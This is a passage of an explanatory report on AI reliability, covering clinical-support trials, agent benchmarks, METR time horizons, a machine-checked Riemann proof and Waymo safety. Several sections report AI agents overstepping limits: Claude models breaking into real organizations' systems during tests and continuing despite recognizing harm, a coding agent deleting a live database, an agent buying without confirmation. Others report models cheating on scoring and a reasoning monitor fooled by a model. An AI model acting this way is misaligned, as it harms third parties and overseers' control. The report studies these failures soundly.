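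Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. The physicians judged what clinicians wrote, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes could reduce the errors found in the notes by more than it improves care. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a small difference that chance could explain.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a 2025 randomized trial that measured patients' outcomes directly, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better with the tool, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. Reviewers considered more than 90% of 1,000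 serious alerts safe and appropriate, so up to 100 may not have been, but nobody linked a serious injury to the tool.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. With about 4,800 patients in each group, the difference has a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points, before allowing for patients who shared a clinician. If failures fell by a sixth, as diagnostic errors did, the difference would be only about 0.3 points, and a trial would need around 60,000 patients to detect it reliably. Two weeks may also be too short for some harms to appear. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Had the child gone home undiagnosed, the harm might have appeared only much later.

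IBM sold Watson for Oncology without a randomized trial, and the program recommended American treatments to hospitals that used different ones. Penda, by contrast, put Kenyan guidelines into its model's instructions and can switch to a better model without retraining. Its clinicians used the tool and made better decisions, judging by their records. But nobody has shown that patients recover more often with either system.

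### Prescribing without a doctor

Watson, the conference-case models and AI Consult all left the decision to a person. Utah has gone further with a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. A renewal continues a treatment a doctor has already chosen, so letting an AI write the first prescription would be a bigger step.

Suppose a state let an AI prescribe acne treatments to new patients and loosened its oversight in stages. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then check only a weekly sample. The AI could choose only from a short list of skin treatments. This design would follow Bobrow and colleagues' advice that builders of expert systems pick routine tasks. The list would limit the damage from a bad choice, much as Watson's small bet limited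 its loss when it wrongly answered "Toronto".

The stages would give the state a chance to stop before many people received poor prescriptions, but they could detect only fairly common mistakes. If the physician found nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 cases with no errors found, the limit would fall to about 0.6%, if later patients resembled the earlier ones and the physician could recognize an error from the record. If a patient left out an important fact, as many did in the Oxford trial, the record might show no visible error.

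## Language-model agents: what reliability measurements show

An AI that renews prescriptions makes one kind of decision repeatedly, but a language-model agent may need dozens of steps to finish a job, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. Yet most benchmarks for agents report one average score from a single run of each task. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University developed measurements for their four parts of reliability (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) and applied them to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

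The group used two benchmarks. The first was a set of 165 questions from GAIA. Most people can answer these questions, but they take several steps, such as finding a figure on a website and combining it with one from a spreadsheet. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent changes bookings and issues refunds in a database for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the group used only the other 26.

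### Repeated runs, reworded requests and broken tools

Each model attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group then had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite each instruction in five ways that imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In other runs, the agent's tools sometimes timed out or returned errors, or dates and field names appeared in a different format. The score for each kind of change is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

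For consistency of outcomes, the group took the share of runs that succeeded on each task, p, and averaged this quantity over all the tasks:

(2p − 1)²

The measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a request, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Take the two agents from the first section, which both solve 80% of requests on average. Agent A has p = 1 on 80 requests and p = 0 on the other 20, so it scores 1 on every request and averages 1. Agent B has p = 0.8 on every request, so it averages (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

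Because each request is run only five times, the published scores make inconsistent agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. B will pass all five runs by luck on about a third of its requests, and those requests will look perfectly consistent. Its expected score is therefore about 0.49 instead of 0.36, and an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0.

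An early version of the study had the opposite problem. Its formula scored any task with mixed results as zero, so four successes out of five counted the same as three. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, and the group corrected it in the final version.

Predictability is based on the agent's own confidence ratings. After each task, the agent rated its chance of being right from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether those ratings match its success rate. Discrimination measures whether it gives higher ratings to the tasks it gets right. An agent that rates its chance at 80 every time and is right 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help users decide which answers to check.

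To measure safety, the group had GPT-4o search the records of each run for broken rules, such as opening a customer's account without checking who was asking. The group left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Over the two years that the models span, accuracy climbed steadily and overall reliability rose only a little. The group's online scoreboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, gives the scores of all 15 agents, old and new. They range as follows:

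| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
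| Tasks with no broken rule | 67% | 99% |

Calibration and rule-following improved clearly. Recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, gave confidence ratings much closer to their real success rates, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency hardly improved, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to attempt a task, so its runs vary more. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

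The best outcome score, 0.87, still allows a lot of variation. An agent would get that score if it gave mixed results on a fifth of its tasks, succeeding four times out of five on each, and got the same result every time on each of the others.

Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence ratings separate good work from bad, improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, and it declined in some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, most models' ratings were nearly useless for this purpose. Watson's confidence scores had been good enough to decide when to buzz on Jeopardy!, but a firm that wanted to send only the doubtful cases to its staff could not rely on most of these agents to identify them.

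The agents coped well with broken tools but less well with changes of wording, which is surprising because "end my plan" and "cancel my subscription" are the same request. Part of the reason may be that the tool test was easy. One call in five hit a fault, but under the group's published procedure the test software retried up to three times, with a rising chance of success, so only about 2% of calls would have failed permanently. The group notes that it tested a small selection of the disruptions an agent meets in practice. Rewording did the most damage on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can start an entirely different search.

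Overall reliability also improved least on GAIA. According to Princeton, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on this benchmark. On τ-bench, where the agent has a fixed set of tools and a narrow range of valid actions, newer models became moderately more reliable. This difference suggests that agents will become dependable sooner in structured jobs than in open-ended ones, though two benchmarks are weak evidence for a general rule.

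### How far to trust the comparison

Accuracy seems to have improved faster than reliability partly because the scales differ. Accuracy can start near zero, but the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, already had an overall reliability of 0.69, because regular failure counts as consistent and a low score can change as little under rewording as a high one. Overall reliability therefore had little room to rise. The best agent's shortfall from a perfect score was less than half the worst agent's for reliability (0.13 against 0.31) and about a quarter for accuracy (20 points against 83). Accuracy still improved more by this measure, but the gap is smaller than the raw figures suggest. The flat results for consistency and discrimination are better evidence of a problem than the overall score.

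Differences in the models' randomness settings also complicate comparisons over time. The group turned off random word choice wherever it could, but this wasn't possible for reasoning models, so those ran on their makers' default settings. Because many of the newer models are reasoning models, this difference could explain some of the lack of progress in consistency, although reasoning models were generally more reliable.

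Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They ran each benchmark with a single set of supporting software, and a different one might have changed the results. A language model judged the rule violations, and could itself be unreliable. The choice and weighting of the measures were partly subjective. They also accept that consistency is sometimes unwanted. A brainstorming tool, for example, should not always produce the same ideas.

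Some agents looked up GAIA's answers on public websites, and a file they could access also contained the answers. The group closed these routes before the final version. An agent that copies the answers will be both accurate and consistent, so leaked answers can inflate measures of reliability as well as capability.

How well the measures predict trouble outside a laboratory is less clear. Rabanser and colleagues discuss an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a customer he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A Canadian tribunal made the airline pay, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. Rabanser and colleagues argue that calibration tests would have exposed such a weakness beforehand. That is plausible only if the tests had covered the airline's own refund rules, since a good score on GAIA would not have shown whether the chatbot would state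 them correctly.

The results show that two years of rapid gains in accuracy did not automatically bring equal gains in reliability. The study included none of the strongest models of late 2026, so it can't show whether reliability has since caught up in the newest agents.

### METR's time horizons

A different measure gives a more favourable picture of progress. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person needs for them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organization pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which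 the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter, because agents succeed more often on shorter tasks.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the figures in METR's data file as of October 2026. The GPT-5 figures below are older and come from *tdko's Shortform*, where the forum user tdo (2025) recorded them when METR published them. METR has since enlarged its task set, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the rest.

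| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
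| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

Between GPT-5 and Mythos Preview, the 50% and 80% horizons both grew about seven and a half times. For most models, the 50% horizon stayed roughly five or six times as long as the 80% horizon. On tasks of a fixed length, though, better models have become much more dependable. GPT-5 would complete a three-hour task less than half the time, while Mythos Preview would complete one about 80% of the time.

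This is compatible with the Princeton results because a horizon does not measure consistency. Agents A and B would both have an 80% success rate, and real agents lie between them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The Princeton formula would give it an outcome score of at least 0.67 on those tasks. An agent's horizon can grow a lot while the share of tasks with mixed results stays the same.

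Many employers would want a success rate above 80%. METR's curve implies that shortening a task by a given factor always multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. For Mythos Preview, going from 17.4 hours to 3.1 hours raises the odds from 1:1 (50%) to 4:1 (80%). Shortening the task by the same factor again, to 33 minutes, would raise them to 16:1 (94%), and a third time, to about 6 minutes, would raise them to 64:1 (just over 98%). An agent that has a 50% chance of completing two days' work might therefore reach 99% only on tasks of a few minutes.

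That last figure is a rough extrapolation, and METR declines to publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve is least trustworthy on the short tasks needed to measure high reliability.

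The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Long time horizons have become hard to measure. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the plausible range for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. Some models also cheat by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, and a program that passes the tests without doing the work is less useful to a customer than one that plainly fails. According to Metavert, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those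 runs out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

### Longer tasks and harder judgements

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which examined public models on work relevant to AI research. These abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to the paper's title. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

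The models did much worse on tasks where they had no automatic way to check their answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures of capability as much as of reliability, but they limit what can be inferred from the time horizons about ordinary jobs, where success is often a matter of judgement.

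Figures from inside the AI companies support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap could come from how the tasks are timed, because METR's task lengths are for someone new to a project, and an experienced employee would often be faster. But that alone probably doesn't explain a factor of 33. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

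### When the simulation was real

MYCIN gave bad advice on cholera because it had no rule for detecting that the case was outside its scope. Several agents went outside their intended conditions in 2026 even though they had plenty of evidence that they were doing so.

AI companies test their models' ability to break into computers on practice targets in a simulated network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during such tests. The models were told there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this error because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as simulated.

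In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and revised its explanation. It now thought that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning had been biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation. The strongest evidence comes from a test in which researchers showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 the same information from the incident, one piece at a time and without the history of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognize that it came from a real system. The model could apparently tell the difference, but interpreted the information differently while it was doing the task.

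Recognizing the danger might not have been enough to stop the model. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This failure therefore differs from MYCIN's and is harder to fix by supplying a missing fact.

A second model, which Anthropic had not released, spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. When it later realized its mistake, it stopped the attack at once. In most reruns, however, the same model continued the attack. Anyone who judged it from the original run alone would have been wrongly reassured, like a firm that tests agent B only once.

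Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It correctly identified its target as a real company, but treated the company as part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. Hints that nobody had authorized the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead.

The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as serious, though in most of them a model would have had no opportunity to behave this way. The models were also running without the safeguards used in the public versions and had been told to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

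Still, its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe. None had combined mixed signs about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so the result does not establish what they would do on the real internet.

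Automatic monitoring would have caught some of these failures. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour in tests. But another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real.

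## Which causes of failure carry over to language-model agents

The software has changed much more since the 1980s than the ways people test, buy and use it. So most of the technical causes of failure in the earlier cases have weakened or taken a new form, while most of the non-technical causes still apply.

| Cause | Example from the earlier cases | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing common sense and narrow scope | MYCIN's advice on cholera | Mostly not, but odd failures remain |
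| Not recognizing limits | MYCIN's lack of any warning in that case | Partly |
| Hand-written knowledge and its upkeep | XCON's 6,200 rules | Partly: retraining replaces rule-writing, but updates can change behaviour |
| Scarce or unrepresentative training cases | Watson for Oncology's invented patients | Partly |
| Tests that measure the wrong thing | The concordance studies | Yes |
| Poor fit with records and routines | The Oncology Expert Advisor after the move to Epic | Yes, although agents read free text much better |
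| Liability | Doctors' caution about MYCIN | Yes |
| Promises made before evidence | IBM's marketing of Watson | Yes |

### Common sense and scope

MYCIN recommended no fluids for cholera because nobody had written a rule about them. Almost any medical text on cholera discusses fluids, so a language model trained on such texts will normally recommend them. The model would probably also flag a sample of amniotic fluid recorded as coming from a man.

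MYCIN's method suited only narrow problems with a limited vocabulary and a fixed list of possible answers, which *Major Lessons from This Work* calls a "closed world". Language models don't need such a list. MYCIN also stored every association in the same form, so a coincidence, such as more left-handed people catching *E. coli* at one hospital, would have been recorded the same way as a causal link, such as an antibiotic that can cause deafness. People write about both causes and correlations, so a language model trained on their writing can usually distinguish the two when a user asks.

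Bobrow and colleagues contrasted programs like MYCIN, which held knowledge for a single task, with more ambitious programs that could use the same knowledge for several purposes. The ultimate goal was to apply general principles and common sense across different fields, but in 1986 the more ambitious programs were too slow for large practical jobs. Language models have come much closer to that goal without anyone writing the principles down for them.

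The remaining failures are often strange. Rabanser and colleagues call it "practical brittleness" when an agent fails because a database returns its columns in a different order, a change that a clerk would hardly notice. The tasks that a language model fails are scattered among similar tasks that it does well, so nobody can describe its scope briefly. MYCIN's builders could describe MYCIN's scope in a sentence, and a doctor who knew that it covered blood infections and meningitis would not have relied on it for cholera. A language model's scope is far wider, but users have more trouble telling whether a task falls within it.

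### Recognizing limits

Unlike MYCIN, a language model can flag a question as beyond its ability, and newer models give confidence ratings that match their average success rate fairly well. The ratings are much less useful for picking out individual mistakes. The best discrimination score in the Princeton study was 0.75. Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 requests correctly, and a firm has staff check the 20 answers with the lowest ratings. At a score of 0.75, the staff would catch about 9 of the 20 mistakes and miss the other 11, assuming the ratings for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

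Users may also check an agent's answers less as it improves, which could cancel most of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, an agent gets 20% of its answers wrong and a wary user catches nine in ten of the mistakes, so 2% of the answers end up wrong. If a later version gets only 2% wrong but the user has come to trust it and catches one mistake in ten, 1.8% end up wrong.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power often build in a safe mode that takes over when uncertainty passes a threshold, according to Rabanser and colleagues. An agent's safe mode could be to stop and ask a person. But in Anthropic's reruns of its cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 often acknowledged that it might do harm and then carried on. A developer who wants an agent to stop when it has doubts may therefore need separate software to enforce the stop.

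### Upkeep and model updates

Nobody has to write thousands of rules for a language model. Its developer trains new versions on more recent text, and between versions a customer can use retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. People had to prepare new literature and cases before Watson for Oncology could use them, but with retrieval a hospital could add a revised guideline on the day it came out.

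Somebody still has to choose the documents, remove outdated ones and decide which takes precedence when two conflict. This is much less work than changing 60 of XCON's rules a week, but it's easy to neglect, because an agent will quote an old guideline as fluently as a new one.

A newer problem is that nobody can list what will be different after a language model is retrained. XCON's maintainers knew which rules they had changed, even if they could not always foresee the effects, but retraining a language model adjusts a huge number of values throughout the network. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

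An update can make a service worse even if the model's average score rises. Suppose a firm uses agent A from the first section, which always solves the same 80 of 100 requests, and has its staff handle the other 20. A new version solves 15 of those 20 but fails on 5 of the original 80, so the score rises from 80% to 90%. But the firm still sends the same 20 requests to its staff, so customers gain nothing from the 15 improvements. They also get wrong answers to 5 requests that the old version solved.

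Retesting everything and drawing up a new list would help the firm, but twenty trials of each request would take 2,000 runs, and the firm would have to repeat them after every update. A smaller test could miss a partial decline. Model companies often let customers stay on a dated version for a while, but they eventually retire old versions, so the customer can only postpone the update. AT&T's programmers had a similar problem keeping PROSE up to date with products that other people changed.

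### Training cases

IBM trained Watson for Oncology on at most a few hundred invented patients for each cancer. A general language model learns from far more medical writing, including descriptions of rare diseases and guidelines from many countries. This broader training doesn't guarantee that a model will recommend S-1 for a patient in Qingdao. But a doctor who tells the model where the patient lives, or gives it the local guideline, has a good chance of getting suitable advice, whereas Watson's users could not correct it in conversation.

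More text doesn't help much if nobody has recorded how decisions turned out, which is a problem for many ordinary business decisions as well as in medicine. A company may record that a manager rejected a supplier, but it will rarely find out how the supplier would have performed. A model can learn from such records what people usually decide, as Watson did, but little about which decisions were right.

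Programming and mathematics are different because a computer can test an answer immediately. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times and train it on the attempts that pass, so the shortage has eased most in the fields where results are easiest to check. This training probably helps explain why METR found that models did much worse on tasks where they could not check their answers automatically.

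### Tests

Tests of the older systems measured agreement with doctors, or skill on cases that had already been tidied up. Agent benchmarks have similar problems. Some report only a single average score, some have leaked answers, and some include tasks that a model can pass by cheating. Rabanser and colleagues describe agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use, including a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

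Even a well-designed benchmark is usually too small to detect rare failures. Running each of the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks five times gives 130 runs. An agent that completed all of them without a serious error could still have a true serious-error rate of about 2.3%, even if the runs were independent. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

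Engineers can't test an aircraft for a billion hours before it carries passengers, so they analyse how each part can fail, estimate the probabilities and add backups to keep any single failure from bringing the aircraft down. This works because they understand the parts. Nobody yet understands how a language model works internally well enough to do the same, so most evidence about its rare failures has to come from use, after some of the harm has happened.

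### Records, routines and liability

Language-model agents avoid some of the trouble that earlier systems had with records. OpenAI's o1 made good diagnoses from emergency notes that nobody had cleaned up, and the best agents in the Princeton study lost no accuracy when the researchers changed the format of the data. But an agent still needs permission to read a hospital's records and further permission to change them. Hospitals also buy their record systems from different companies. MYCIN's builders could not get money for a cable to the laboratory's computer, whereas an agent's developer may be able to connect cheaply but have to wait months for a security review.

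A program also has to work at the user's pace. Bobrow and colleagues present a case study of the Dipmeter Advisor, which the oilfield company Schlumberger built to interpret measurements from boreholes. The first version was too slow, and they remark that a system that slows down an expert "has only negative value". Penda's choice of GPT-4o over a slower but stronger model shows that speed is still a problem with language models.

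Liability has become more complicated. With MYCIN, the doctor decided on the treatment and was clearly responsible for it. When an agent acts alone, no person makes that decision, so the firm that deployed it, the company that built it and the customer who gave it instructions may all blame one another. The tribunal in the Air Canada case held the airline responsible for its chatbot. If courts generally do the same, firms will have a strong reason to keep agents away from tasks where a mistake is expensive, even if the agents score well on benchmarks.

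### Promises and direct adoption

Companies still have reason to promise more than they can show, but their customers may now be harder to mislead. Unreliability was the most common worry about AI in Anthropic's global study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. People can also try many models themselves for little or no money. The hospital executive who misunderstood Watson's database had to rely largely on what IBM told him. A doctor can now give a language model a difficult recent case, with the patient's details removed, and judge the answer.

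Employees can adopt language models themselves, which avoids many of the obstacles that stopped earlier systems. MYCIN needed a computer that hospitals did not own, and the Oncology Expert Advisor needed other hospitals to upload their patients' records. A language model needs only an internet connection, and staff may start using one before their employer has a policy on it. When they correct its mistakes without reporting them, the employer has no record like the factory reports that Digital used to find XCON's errors.

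Generality also changes the economics. XCON could only configure computers, and MYCIN covered too few infections to pay for itself. Training a general model costs an enormous amount, but many customers share that cost, so adding a small task may take only an afternoon of writing instructions. A model that is useless for one job can still be useful for another. Many of the systems in Gill's survey depended on a particular developer and fell out of use when that person left. A firm that uses a general model loses less when one employee leaves, but it depends on the company that supplies the model.

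The price of a given level of performance has also been falling quickly, which can improve reliability as well as access. Asking an agent the same question five times and taking the majority answer costs five times as much as asking once, but if the price per answer falls by 90%, five answers cost half of what one did before. Cheaper computing doesn't lower the cost of human checking, so it helps most where a machine can do the checking.

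### The Riemann hypothesis and machine checking

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Anthropic's Claude. Language models can make subtle mistakes in long arguments, and this one ran to 17 million lines, more than any person could read. Yet mathematicians were confident within a day that it was correct, because it was written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

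In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from results already proved, regardless of who wrote the step or how plausible it sounds. Claude could therefore have made any number of false starts without harming the final result.

The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four points. The statement of the hypothesis was correct, and experts had already vetted it as part of Lean's shared mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly the vetted statement. Finally, several checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The checks ran on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original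 files could not have interfered. Agents sometimes cheat on tests, so it makes sense to design checks that don't rely on the good behaviour of whatever produced the answer.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independently written kernel found no errors in any of the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend. If an author without a checker had a 99.999% chance of getting each of these right, independently of the rest, the chance of getting them all right would be about one in three million, so no realistic improvement in the author's accuracy could have replaced the checker.

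Rubinstein ran the check with the help of Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. That connection matters little, because the kernels determined whether the proof was valid, and anyone can repeat the check with the published scripts. He also began a guide for human readers, which by November 22 was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Mathematicians therefore knew the hypothesis was true before anyone had fully explained the proof in ordinary mathematical language.

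People still had to make sure that the formal statement meant what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had settled in advance. For most other work, nobody has written an exact definition of success, and a checker can only enforce the definition it receives. Software tests are in between, because they cover only the situations their author thought of.

An imperfect checker can still help a lot. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker rejects 90% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Of every 100 answers, 78 pass and 2 of those are wrong, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 2.6%. But if the checker tends to miss the same errors as the agent and rejects only 30% of the wrong answers, nearly 16% of the answers that pass are wrong. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor had this weakness when it accepted Mythos 5's argument that nothing was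 real.

Hand-written rules could be useful again for checking a language model's output, because they are consistent, people can read them, and their mistakes are unlikely to match the model's. A rule that blocks bevacizumab for patients with serious bleeding can work without encoding anything else about cancer. Such rules would catch only the dangers somebody had thought to list, so they would reduce the number of serious errors without improving the rest of the advice.

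### Actions and untraceable errors

Agents can do harm directly, whereas MYCIN could have harmed a cholera patient only if a doctor followed its advice. Rabanser and colleagues mention that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Both agents broke a rule they had been given. Controls outside the model are more dependable. A payment system can block any purchase made without a code that only the user has, and a database can block deletions by accounts that lack permission. These controls work however the agent reasons, but they make it less useful because someone has to be available to approve its actions. Frequent approval requests may also teach people to click "yes" without reading.

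Agents also work fast and in large numbers. An agent that follows the rules on 99% of tasks seems safe if it does one task a day, because it breaks a rule only about once every three months. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day should expect ten violations daily. Most might be trivial, but the company can't assume they all will be.

The cause of a mistake is harder to find in a language model than in an expert system. Developers could look for the rule or penalty behind a mistake by XCON or DXplain, but a language model has no single rule or penalty to correct. Its mistakes are also as fluently written as its correct answers.

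Asking a language model for its reasons helps less than it seems to. The model can persuasively justify almost any answer, including a wrong one, and the justification may not describe how it reached the answer. MYCIN's explanations at least showed the rule it was using.

Random variation in an agent's output also slows repairs. A developer who corrected one of DXplain's penalties could rerun the case once and see whether the ranking of diseases had improved. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs, the developer needs 20 runs on average to see it again. After attempting a repair, the developer would need 59 runs without the mistake to be 95% confident that its rate had fallen below 5%.

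### Waymo's mixed record

Like language-model agents, Waymo's driverless taxis act without a person approving each step, and the company publishes unusually detailed safety data. Through June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

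The human rate is adjusted upward because drivers don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without the adjustment it would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have had 74% fewer injury crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a similar result. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police.

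The IIHS figures are also limited, because robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to be injured (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and because IIHS researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. IIHS concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that the available data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion. These limits could change the size of Waymo's advantage but are unlikely to account for all of it.

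Neither comparison covers freeways, because Waymo's human benchmark excludes them and its driverless cars did not use them during the period IIHS studied. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. In June 2026 it recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 cases in which they had driven into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software reportedly could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

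Waymo paused its freeway service in May, made changes, and gradually restored it from late July. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on November 5 three of its cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over problems with closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

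The cars' failure is close to the brittleness McCarthy described. They drove very well in the conditions that made up most of their record, but they entered closed lanes that most human drivers would have avoided, and the first repair did not solve the problem.

Waymo's failures clustered on freeways, so California could ban the cars there and leave them on city streets, where Waymo was still providing more than half a million rides a week. Regulators would have had a harder choice if the same number of dangerous errors had been scattered at random across every kind of road.

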